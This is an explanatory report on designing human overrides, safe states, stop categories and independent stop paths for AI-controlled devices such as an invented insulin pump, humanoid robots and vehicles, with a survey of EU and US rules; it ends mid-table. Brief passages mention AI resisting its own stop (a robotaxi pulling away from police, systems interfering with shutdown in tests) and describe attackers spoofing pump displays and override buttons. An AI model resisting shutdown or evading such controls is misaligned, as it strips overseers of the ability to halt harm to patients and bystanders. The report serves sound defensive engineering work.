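# Human override and recovery when AI fails or is compromised in safety-critical devices

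## What an override is and what it must recover from

Software trained on data rather than written rule by rule now partly controls many machines that can hurt people, including some insulin pumps, cars, warehouse robots and industrial controllers. This software sometimes gives harmful output, and attackers sometimes get into it. An *override* is any means by which a person replaces, blocks or ends the AI component's control of the device. After an override, recovery means keeping the patient treated or the plant running by other means, repairing the fault, and deciding when the AI may run again.

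A *safety-critical device* is one that can injure or kill someone by acting wrongly or by failing to act. An insulin pump that delivers too much can kill, and one that delivers none also harms the patient, usually more slowly. An override should therefore bring the device to a *safe state*, a condition in which the hazard is under control. Switching the device off sometimes achieves this, but not always. When stopping would be dangerous, the device needs a *fallback*, a simpler automatic or manual control that runs it while the AI component is out of action.

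### The example pump

The example pump is an invented hospital device, and all its numbers are illustrative. A sensor under the patient's skin measures glucose. Every 5 minutes, a learned controller (a model trained on the records of earlier patients) uses the latest readings to set the pump's insulin rate. A nurse can suspend the controller and run the pump at a fixed rate that a doctor has prescribed. A ward has 20 of these pumps. The maker has 10,000 in use across all its hospitals, all running the same software.

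The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to pin down on this device:

- An *emergency stop* is an override, started by a single human action, that halts hazardous motion or output. Here it would be a button that cuts power to the pump's motor.
- A *monitor* is a separate function that checks the AI component's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm or switches to the fallback. A small program that sounds an alarm when glucose is falling while the insulin rate climbs would count.
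- *Takeover time* runs from the alarm, or from the first sign of trouble, until a person has effective control. If the alarm sounds at 03:00 and the nurse has the fixed rate running at 03:04, it is 4 minutes.
- A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables two parts that designers meant to back each other up, such as a dead battery that takes out both the controller and its alarm.
- *Flaw remediation* is identifying, correcting, testing and installing the repair of a defect or vulnerability, in this case on 10,000 pumps.

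### Approving, correcting, taking over and stopping

"Human in the loop" can mean that a person must approve an action before it happens, or that a person can step in while it happens. The phrase is of little use until someone specifies which meaning applies. Stepping in also covers three separate acts.

Requiring approval beforehand, the strictest arrangement on paper, would be impractical for the example pump. Each pump sets a new rate 12 times an hour, so a ward with 20 pumps would generate 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. A nurse who had to answer them would have time for nothing else and would probably soon stop reading them. Approval makes more sense for rare, large actions, such as doubling a patient's rate.

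Correcting one decision means rejecting or changing a single output and leaving the AI in charge of the next. Suppose the controller sets a rate of 3 units an hour and the nurse cuts it to 1. Five minutes later the controller runs again on the same sensor, and if the sensor is wrong, it sets the rate back to 3. Correction therefore suits an isolated error but not a persistent fault.

Taking over removes the AI from control for as long as the person wants. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the example of a self-parking car. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car's path every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking she gives that up, but she can still pause the manoeuvre while small children walk past, take over the fine control, or change a setting once so that the car turns earlier. Herrmann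 designs all of these interventions to be temporary. After a certain time or event, the automation resumes control, and the interface makes this clear to the user.

That design suits a working parking system that has trouble with a tree, but it seems wrong for a device that someone suspects is faulty. A takeover that expires by itself returns the patient to the controller that the nurse distrusted, possibly while she is at another bed. For faults and attacks, a person should have to hand control back deliberately.

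Stopping the device is the override that requires the least knowledge. A nurse can press a stop button without knowing the right dose, whereas correcting a dose or choosing a fixed rate requires some idea of what the dose should be. The drawback is that the device no longer does its job once it is stopped.

| Form of control | When the person acts | What happens at the pump's next 5-minute step |
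| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving beforehand | Before a new rate takes effect | The pump waits for another approval |
| Correcting one decision | After the controller has set a rate | The controller sets a new rate from the same sensor |
| Taking over | At any point | The fixed rate continues until someone hands control back |
| Stopping | At any point | No insulin flows until someone restarts delivery |

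### Control over what the model learns

A person can also be in the loop by overseeing the model's training. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, in a handbook from the library of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, distinguishes this from control over a medical device's use. Controlling the learning means deciding which version of a model goes into clinical use, while controlling the use means being able to override or stop the device. A device can have one without the other. For example, a device with an emergency stop can still run a model that keeps changing on its own without anyone vetting the changes.

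Neither kind of control can replace the other. An engineer who vets every new version of the pump's controller cannot correct a wrong dose as it happens. A nurse who suspends the controller protects one patient but leaves the model unchanged, so the same flaw is still running on 19 other pumps on the ward and 9,980 elsewhere. The handbook chapter also describes devices whose users can return the model to an earlier state or to the factory default, which makes control over the learning a recovery tool. This control also carries a risk, because an attacker would want access to any channel through which the maker can change the model on 10,000 pumps.

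AI safety researchers usually use "control" to mean something closer to what the nurse does. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities, defines it as monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed.

### Failure without an error signal

Most conventional parts give some sign when they fail. A jammed motor draws too much current, a crashed program stops responding, and a missing message trips a timer. Engineers have designed alarms around such signs for decades.

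A learned controller often gives no sign that it has failed. It is a mathematical function fitted to examples, and it returns a number for every input, even one unlike any of the examples. The number for an unfamiliar patient has the same form as the number for a familiar one. The device also has no correct answer to check that number against, because it relies on the controller to supply the answer.

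A glucose sensor that has drifted might read 12 mmol/L when the patient's blood glucose is 6. (Again, the figures are illustrative.) The controller raises the insulin rate from 1 unit an hour to 3, which would be reasonable if the reading were correct. The motor delivers exactly 3, the screen shows 12 and 3, and the self-test passes, so no part of the device detects an error. Over the next hour the patient gets two units too many and moves towards low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, seizures and death.

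Song and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which establishes that the specification and the finished system meet the user's needs. The pump could pass every verification check ("returns a rate within the permitted range, every 5 minutes") throughout that hour.

The same thing happens outside hospitals. *The Law of Stop*, a study by a law professor (Perez, 2026), discusses the 2016 crash in which a Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a white tractor-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, and a vision system cannot raise an alarm about an obstacle it has not detected.

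So the first sign of trouble often has to come from outside the AI component, such as from a monitor with its own source of information, a finger-prick blood test, or a nurse who notices the patient sweating.

### Malfunction and compromise

A *malfunction* is harmful output that nobody intended. Possible causes include a defect, drift, bad sensor data, or a situation that the training data did not cover. In a *compromise*, an attacker has changed or controls the AI component, its inputs, its software or its displays. The two can look identical at the bedside, but they require very different things from an override.

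In a malfunction, the nurse can usually trust the screen and the buttons. The drifted sensor produces a wrong glucose figure, but the screen correctly shows what the controller received and what the pump is delivering, and the controller stops when she presses "suspend". This can fail if, for example, a single processor runs the controller, the screen and the suspend button, because one crash can then freeze all three (a common-cause failure), though even then the fault does not react to what she does.

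An attacker who has taken over the pump's software can react, and can hide what the pump is doing. The screen can show a glucose of 6 and a rate of 1 while the motor delivers 5. The suspend button can turn grey, as it should, without stopping delivery, and the log can show a normal night. The attacker can also choose the moment, perhaps when one nurse is covering the whole ward, and can attack many pumps at once because they all run the same software. If the override can be reached over the network, the attacker can also use it to hurt people, for example by suspending 20 pumps at once.

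Three practical differences follow. They are inferences from the definitions more than findings from field data, but they shape nearly every later design choice.

- **The path of the override.** For a malfunction of the controller, a software button may do, provided it doesn't depend on the controller. For a compromise, the command has to reach the motor by a route that the attacker's software cannot block or fake.
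- **The evidence.** After a malfunction, the pump's own log is the best record of what went wrong. After a compromise it is a document that the attacker may have edited, and the nurse needs a reading from something else, such as a separate blood-glucose meter.
- **The way back.** A replaced sensor may be enough to end a malfunction. Restarting a compromised pump may simply restart the attacker's code, and every other pump in the fleet is now under suspicion.

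The nurse cannot be expected to know whether the device has malfunctioned or been compromised, because a sweating patient with normal-looking readings is consistent with both. If the device has only one override, it should be one that works in a compromise, because that kind will generally work in a malfunction too, but the reverse isn't true.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez attempted a count using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms from AI, which held 1,480 incidents as of May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding instructions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He then dropped the 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

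In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. If a company withdrew a product only after the harm was complete, that did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as the developer made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 were technical cut-offs that triggered inside the system in real time, the closest in the data to an automatic emergency stop.

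He also coded what could have stopped the system in the 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist. The gap was legal in 506 of these, meaning that the means to intervene existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to compel their use, and technical in the other 126. Where the harm was physical, however, 51 gaps were technical and 13 were legal. One of the 51 involved a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The robot lacked adequate real-time detection of the hazard, and a court order could not have helped in the second or two available.

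For makers of pumps and robots this is the most relevant result in the study, and it is also one of the weaker ones:

- Perez had not registered the breakdown by type of harm in advance and calls it exploratory.
- It rests on 64 incidents. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots, with 9 assorted others. So the evidence about machines that move is around two dozen cases.
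- The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.32. For the finer choice between a legal and a technical gap there is no agreement figure at all.
- When Perez re-examined 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, he changed 5.

The direction of the physical-harm result is plausible anyway, and it would take a lot of miscoding to reverse a margin of 51 to 13.

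The 80% figure is not the failure rate of overrides, because the database records things that went wrong and, as Perez acknowledges, a stop that averts the harm is less likely to get into it. When a nurse suspends a pump in time, there is no news story. The catalogue also leans towards recent and visible incidents, with a median date in 2024 and many deepfakes, so its mix of harms is a poor guide to hospitals or factories. The count does show that unused stops are common even among recorded failures, since the 340 incidents are more than a third of the no-stop total. Perez's introduction also describes a case that involves no AI. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.

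Much of Perez's argument concerns AI that works against its own stop mechanism. Such a component would behave somewhat like an attacker, which would blur the line between malfunction and compromise. He found two candidates in 1,213 incidents, and only one involved a device, a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. This is weak evidence that this is a present danger in devices, and a controller that only outputs an insulin rate has few ways to work against its stop mechanism.

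### What the rules require

If there is mostly no technical means of stopping physical harms, a legal duty to build one would be useful. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, standards and company policies, and found seven with binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of the Korean acts) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or its use.

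His count leaves out laws on activities that predate AI but now use it, such as vehicle codes, and his list includes no medical-device or machinery regulations. Industrial robots are still subject to stop duties, since machinery law required emergency stops long before anyone put a learned model in a robot.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is one of the non-binding instruments. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. This covers more than a stop button, because "supersede" and "disengage" both describe a takeover. It also applies to attacked systems as well as defective ones, since either can behave in ways "inconsistent with its intended use". But the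 item sets no time limit and no test. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the framework as voluntary and still maintained as of August 2026.

The EU AI Act goes further. The human overseer of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to do several things, two of which the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists separately. Under point (d) of paragraph 4, the overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output, which matches correcting one decision as described above. The Act's "override" is therefore narrower than the usual engineering sense. Under point (e), the overseer can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

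The duty falls first on the provider, who must supply a system that staff can interrupt. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must itself suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Perez complains that the Act leaves the hard questions open, including what counts as a safe state and under what conditions operation may resume. Point (e) also doesn't require the stop to work while an attacker controls the software. Article 15 covers cybersecurity separately.

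None of this binds device makers yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Under its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a device's treatment depends on which of the two sections of Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product law that covers it. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, while only a handful of the Act's articles, not including Article 14, apply to products under Section B.

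| Where the AI sits | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices (Section A) | Yes, unless the Commission limits it because device law gives equal or better protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots (now Section B) | No. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Those must apply by 2 August 2028 |
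| Road vehicles (Section B) | No. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules | No fixed date |
| Safety components in water, gas, heating or electricity supply (Annex III) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Machinery used to be in Section A. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* traces its move to recital 42 of the amending law, which cites concern that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would overlap. Medical devices remained in Section A. *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, describes their treatment as a partial compromise and welcomes the later date.

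The controller in the example pump would fairly clearly be high-risk. Under the amended Article 6, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, as the failure of a controller that doses insulin plainly would. EU device law also requires an outside body to assess a pump like this, so Article 14 would apply to the controller from August 2028. However, under the amended Article 111, systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 14 might therefore not apply for years to the 10,000 pumps now in hospitals, and a maker who wanted to avoid its requirements would have a reason not to change the old design.

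## Choosing the safe state and the kind of stop

Article 14 leaves it to device makers to work out what a safe state is. They need to settle this before choosing any button or switch, because cutting the power makes a factory robot arm harmless but makes a walking robot fall over. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List every output that can hurt someone, including no output at all. For the example pump these are too much insulin, too little, and none.
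2. For each one, ask what happens if the device stops at once, and follow the answer for as long as the stop could last. For a pacemaker that means seconds, and for a pump it means hours.
3. Separate the operating conditions in which the answer differs, and choose a safe state for each. A robot standing still and the same robot in mid-stride are two conditions.
4. Choose the kind of stop that brings the device from that condition to its safe state.
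5. Choose a fallback.

All of this has to happen before an emergency. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, likewise advises industrial teams to define a robot's approved exit states in advance, so that withdrawing its authorisation triggers the right response.

Step 2 is easy to cut short. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so keeping it stopped also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died.

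A safe state is *passive* if it lasts without power, computation or supplies, like a parked car with its handbrake on. It is *active* if something has to keep working to maintain it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for walking robots, but it is useful for any device. Where a passive state exists, it is usually the better choice, especially against an attacker, because it leaves less to interfere with.

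### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine) immediately. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to rest, and then removes it.
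- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts. Once a motor has no power, faulty or hostile software can no longer move it, but whatever the motor was holding up may drop. *Stop Categories*, an explainer on the Chinese blogging site CSDN, gives the example of a vertical machine axis, which will probably need a mechanical brake to catch it. Category 1 avoids a violent halt but relies on the drive working correctly for a little longer, so it makes sense to add a timer that cuts the power even if the drive fails.

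ISO 13850 sets further conditions for an emergency stop. Perez quotes two: it is "initiated by a single human action" and it "shall override all other functions". An "Are you sure?" box would break the first condition, and an AI component that could postpone the stop until it had finished its task would break the second. Ding and colleagues add that the emergency stop supplements guards and sensors but cannot replace them, and that the machine must not restart until someone resets it by hand.

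According to *Stop Categories*, an emergency stop also may not use category 2, but the same explainer recommends category 2 for equipment that needs power to stay safe. On a strict reading, a device that is safe only while powered cannot have a compliant emergency stop. The categories apply to pumps and pacemakers only by analogy, but their designers still have to decide what should happen to the power and when.

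### Stops that need a sequence or coordination

Perez uses an escalator, a process plant and a railway to show how the task of stopping changes with the machine.

On an escalator, anyone nearby can see the hazard and stopping is generally safe, but a sudden halt can throw riders forward. Ordinary halts therefore use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the emergency button stops them at once. The remaining difficulty is getting people to press it. After the death near Boston described above, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes.

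A chemical plant cannot stop that way. It holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers set the order of the shutdown steps in advance. For a reaction that gives off heat, this typically means shutting off the feed first and leaving the cooling and the stirrer running. A separate safety system with its own sensors and valves starts the sequence when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. If an AI component controls the cooling, switching that component off must leave the coolant flowing.

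The sequence also limits who can order a stop. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown, but give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This compromise seems reasonable where a badly executed stop can kill people.

A stopped train blocks the next one. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail, which would go off under the next train and warn its driver. Crews can now clip a wire across the rails to make the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied.

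The passenger alarm follows the same logic. On current trains, pulling it applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The delay is sensible, but passengers need to know about it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

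Warehouse robots that share an aisle have the same problem as the railway. The hospital ward has a similar problem, because suspending all 20 pumps at once leaves the nurse with 20 patients to check.

Perez's fourth case is agentic AI, where one activity runs across models, software tools and cloud services, so halting one part can leave the others running. A robot that takes instructions from a remote model has a mild form of this problem, because cutting the connection stops new instructions but not the movement already under way.

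### Devices that have to keep running

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but Perez notes that the order let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". An override in the air can disable one automatic function, as long as the crew or a simpler system can land the aircraft without it.

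A pacemaker is a harder case because some patients' hearts barely beat without it. If pacing stops, such a patient can faint within seconds and may die. The safe state is therefore continued pacing at a steady rate. Doctors can already put most pacemakers in this state by holding a magnet over the device, which makes it pace at a fixed rate instead of adjusting to what it senses from the heart.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

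A walking robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop makes it fall, possibly onto someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes that an emergency stop instead run a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable posture. This works only from certain states, which the paper calls the safe-stoppable envelope, and a robot can leave that envelope within one stride.

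Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find where such a stop fails to meet existing safety standards. A Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (a set of beams that detects anyone crossing it) and an emergency-stop button were connected to a safety-rated controller, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio.

Engineers can rate that external equipment with established methods. In the conventional Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the final link is a pair of monitored switches that cut the motor power and have about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the final link is the robot's own balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating and has no established failure rate.

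Detecting a person and getting the command to the robot took roughly a tenth of a second. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but with one foot in the air it must first complete the step, and braking too hard can topple it. The worst-case total was about 1.1 seconds. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so the light curtain would have to stand almost 1.8 metres from the hazard, plus an allowance for reaching through. That is more than the width of the cell, and the calculation doesn't include any movement of the robot towards the person.

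The team also cut communications in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in five, and the team has left reliability figures to a follow-up study.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this halt to category 1, but it looks more like category 2 because the power stays on to keep the robot balanced. A robot that sat or knelt before losing power would fit category 1 better and would end in a passive state.

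If the robot can no longer stop upright, a controlled fall may be better than a failed attempt to stand. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping controller for the G1 along with two estimators. One estimates the probability that the controller will succeed from the robot's current state. The other scores the danger of a fall, using height, tilt and speed as training signals. When a stop command arrives, the robot tries to stand still only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so they resist movement as it falls.

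In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded less often at higher speeds, with a limit of around 2 to 3 metres a second. Long and colleagues tested the decision rule on a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, of which 797 would have ended in a fall. The rule caught 766 of these and wrongly approved the other 31.

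However, it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every rejected stop ends in a damped fall, the rule raises the number of falls from 797 to 2,288, nearly all of them damped. It then reduces total harm only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop. Long and colleagues describe their damping mode as deliberately simple, so it is far from certain that damping reduces harm that much. For movements unlike the training data, the paired estimates approved between 2.8% and 18.5% of the stops that would have failed, depending on the settings and the trained model.

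They also ran five movements on a real G1 robot, 30 times each. The movement that the estimator had rated most dangerous failed 28 times, and the other four failed 3, 1, 1 and 1 times. This supports the method, but the check was not independent, because the team had not recorded the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings.

A stopping controller like this could help when the software directing the robot's task malfunctions. It offers little protection if the sensors or computer it shares with that software are faulty or controlled by an attacker. For now, protection has to come mostly from keeping people out of range and the robot slow. Ding and colleagues likewise recommend limiting walking speed to what the robot can recover from and treating balance faults as fall hazards that need physical protection.

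Existing standards don't cover self-balancing mobile robots at industrial sites. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots omits the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is at the committee-draft stage. It covers only industrial environments, so it would not apply to a humanoid robot in a hospital or a home.

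Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, described the timetable for the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots in ZDNet Korea's February 2026 article *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Publication is planned for around May 2028, less than three months before the EU's new AI requirements for machinery must apply. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026 and excludes explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

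### The fallback ladder

Most devices have options between normal running and a full stop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises operators of industrial plant to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. It also tells them to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. The guidance does not set out a particular ladder, but four rungs cover most cases:

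1. Reduced output. The AI stays in charge within tighter limits, such as a lower top speed or maximum dose. This suits a system whose performance is in doubt, as long as something outside the AI enforces the limit.
2. A simple non-AI controller. This can be a fixed rate, a timetable, or a plain rule like a thermostat's.
3. Manual control. A person runs the device, which requires working controls, a reading the person can trust, and enough practice. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the skill of operating equipment by hand.
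4. Full stop. This needs the fewest working parts, but it is safe only if the stopped state is safe for as long as it will last.

The rungs are ordered from the most function to the least, but a device can skip rungs on the way down. Choosing a rung requires a list of the sensors, software, processors, power supplies and people that each one needs. The device should move to the highest rung that is safe in the present condition and needs nothing that has failed or that an attacker may control. If every rung needs the same part, the failure of that part can disable the whole ladder, which is a common-cause failure. Preventing this depends partly on wiring and switching. The manual rung also depends on how quickly a person can take over.

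If the example pump's glucose sensor has drifted, the pump can't safely use the AI, however tightly its output is limited, or any simple controller that relies on the same sensor. A fixed rate still works because it uses no sensor. If an attacker controls the pump's software, the fixed rate may be unavailable too, since the same software may drive the motor. The remaining option is to cut the motor's power and give insulin by injection, a manual fallback outside the device.

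The table applies the procedure to seven devices. The entries are design judgements and would need a proper hazard analysis for any real product.

| Device | Main hazard | Safe state | Kind of stop | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed robot arm | Hits or crushes someone | At rest with mechanical brakes on | Category 0, or category 1 if a sudden halt could throw the load | Slow manual control |
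| Driverless car | Collision | Stationary, out of the traffic | Controlled stop, then drive power off | Lower speed, then a human driver |
| Chemical reactor | Runaway reaction or toxic release | Feed off, cooling on, pressure under control | Fixed shutdown sequence | Conventional controller, then trained operators |
| Aircraft in flight | Loss of control | On the ground | None in the air; the crew disconnect the suspect function | Simpler automatic modes, then manual flight |
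| Pacemaker, dependent patient | Missed heartbeats | Steady pacing | None | Fixed-rate pacing |
| Walking humanoid | Hits someone or falls on them | Sitting or kneeling with power off | Controlled stop, or a damped fall if it cannot stay upright | People do the task, outside the robot's range |
| Example pump | Too much insulin, or none for hours | Depends on the patient's glucose | Motor off for a short time | Fixed low rate, then injections |

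### Working through the example pump

Suppose the patient makes no insulin of her own and needs 1 unit an hour to keep her glucose steady. Each extra unit lowers it by 2 mmol/L, and each missing unit raises it by the same amount. These figures are illustrative and ignore meals and the fact that insulin acts over several hours.

With the drifted sensor described earlier, the patient's true glucose was 6 and the controller was delivering 3 units an hour. If a nurse notices after 30 minutes, the patient has 1 surplus unit of insulin in her body. Returning the rate to 1 unit an hour would let the surplus take her glucose down to about 4, at the edge of low blood sugar. Suspending all insulin for an hour withholds 1 unit, which cancels the surplus and leaves her at 6. A full stop is therefore the right response when glucose is falling, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered, and a patient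 whose glucose is already low also needs sugar.

Suspending the pump becomes harmful if it goes on too long. In this example, glucose after a suspension of *h* hours is 4 + 2*h*, so it reaches 10 after three hours and 16 after six, and is still rising. Without insulin, the body also starts to produce acids that can build up to a life-threatening level. A suspended pump therefore needs an alarm that sounds well before then, in case the nurse is busy elsewhere.

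A fixed low rate avoids this, which is why it needs its own rung. Suppose a doctor has prescribed 0.8 units an hour as the fallback. At that rate, the patient's glucose would rise from 6 to 9.2 over eight hours, compared with 22 if the pump delivered nothing. The doctor deliberately sets the rate slightly too low, because low glucose usually does harm faster than high glucose. This fallback still isn't safe without regular finger-prick tests. If the patient's need dropped to 0.6 units an hour overnight, the same rate would lower her glucose from 6 to 2.8.

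Often the nurse won't know which situation she is in. Suspending insulin for 15 minutes raises the patient's glucose by only about 0.5 mmol/L, so she can stop the pump first, do a finger-prick test, and then choose:

| Condition | Safe state |
| --- | --- |
| Glucose low or falling | No insulin until it recovers, and sugar if needed |
| Glucose steady, sensor or controller suspect | Fixed low rate with regular finger-prick tests |
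| Glucose unknown | No insulin for the few minutes a blood test takes |
| Pump software possibly under an attacker's control | Motor power off, insulin by injection |

Stopping first works less well for the whole ward. If one nurse suspends all 20 pumps and needs five minutes for each patient, the last patient waits 100 minutes and her glucose rises by about 3.3 mmol/L. That rise is probably tolerable, but the nurse should see patients whose glucose was already high first. If the ward has reason to trust the pumps' basic software, switching patients who are not at risk of low glucose to the fixed rate would give the nurse much more time.

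## Building an override path that does not depend on the AI

Pressing "stop" on the example pump should stop the motor even when the controller has frozen or an attacker has taken it over. That depends on every part that carries the command to the motor. If the AI component also relies on one of those parts, a single fault there could disable both the AI and the override, which is called a common-cause failure.

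### Tracing the path

Suppose the pump's first design has a "suspend" button on its touchscreen. The operating system passes each touch to the pump's main program, which signals the learned controller to stop setting rates and sends a rate of zero to the motor driver, the circuit that feeds current to the motor. Everything between the screen and the driver runs on the same processor as the learned controller.

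A designer can check such a path by asking, for each part, whether the stop would still work if that part froze or if an attacker controlled it. The check should also cover parts that carry no signal, such as the battery.

| Shared part | How it can defeat the override | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | A crashed program never reads the button; an attacker's program reads it and ignores it | A route to the motor that bypasses the processor |
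| Power supply | A cut-off switch that needs power to operate is useless when the battery is flat | A switch that needs power to keep the motor running |
| Network | A stop sent from the nurses' station arrives late or not at all | A button on the device itself |
| Display | The screen shows "suspended" while the motor turns, so the nurse walks away | A light wired to the motor current |
| Update channel | One bad update changes the controller and the stop software on 10,000 pumps | A stop without software, or with software that the channel cannot rewrite |

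The remedy for the power supply stops the device whenever power fails, which suits a robot arm with mechanical brakes but not a pacemaker.

Running the override and the AI on separate processors loses much of its benefit if one update server can write to both. This link is easy to miss because the update channel is idle most of the time and does not appear on wiring diagrams.

In some products, the override path includes the model. For example, a language model may interpret a worker's spoken "stop" and then call the function that halts the robot. Some AI systems have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the stop command must not pass through the model.

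### Hard-wired, separate-processor and same-processor designs

In a hard-wired design, the button opens the motor's supply circuit. If the motor runs only while current flows through the button's closed contacts, a broken wire also stops the pump. An attacker cannot change this path remotely because it contains no software. However, a hard-wired button can only stop the pump, not run it at the fixed low rate.

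A separate-processor design puts a second, much simpler processor between the AI's processor and the motor driver. The AI's processor requests a rate, and the second processor either passes that rate on or substitutes the prescribed fixed rate. The design can survive a complete takeover of the AI's processor if the link between the two carries only a number, which the second processor checks, and if the second processor has its own power and a protected way to receive updates.

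Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that separate computers duplicate hardware, which doesn't suit devices with tight limits on size, weight and power. They put the AI and its override on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran Linux and a neural network. The other ran a small real-time operating system, a simple controller and the safety monitor. Only the second machine could access the sensors and the motor.

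One test paired a neural network with a monitor that could switch control to a simple controller. The system had to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over within moments if control lapses. The network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to respond, and the control cycle was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest response arrived with about 0.02 milliseconds to spare. The monitor also checked that responses were fresh, so a late one could trigger the switch. After a strong push, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the pole back to balance.

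| Design | Added cost | What it survives | What can still defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
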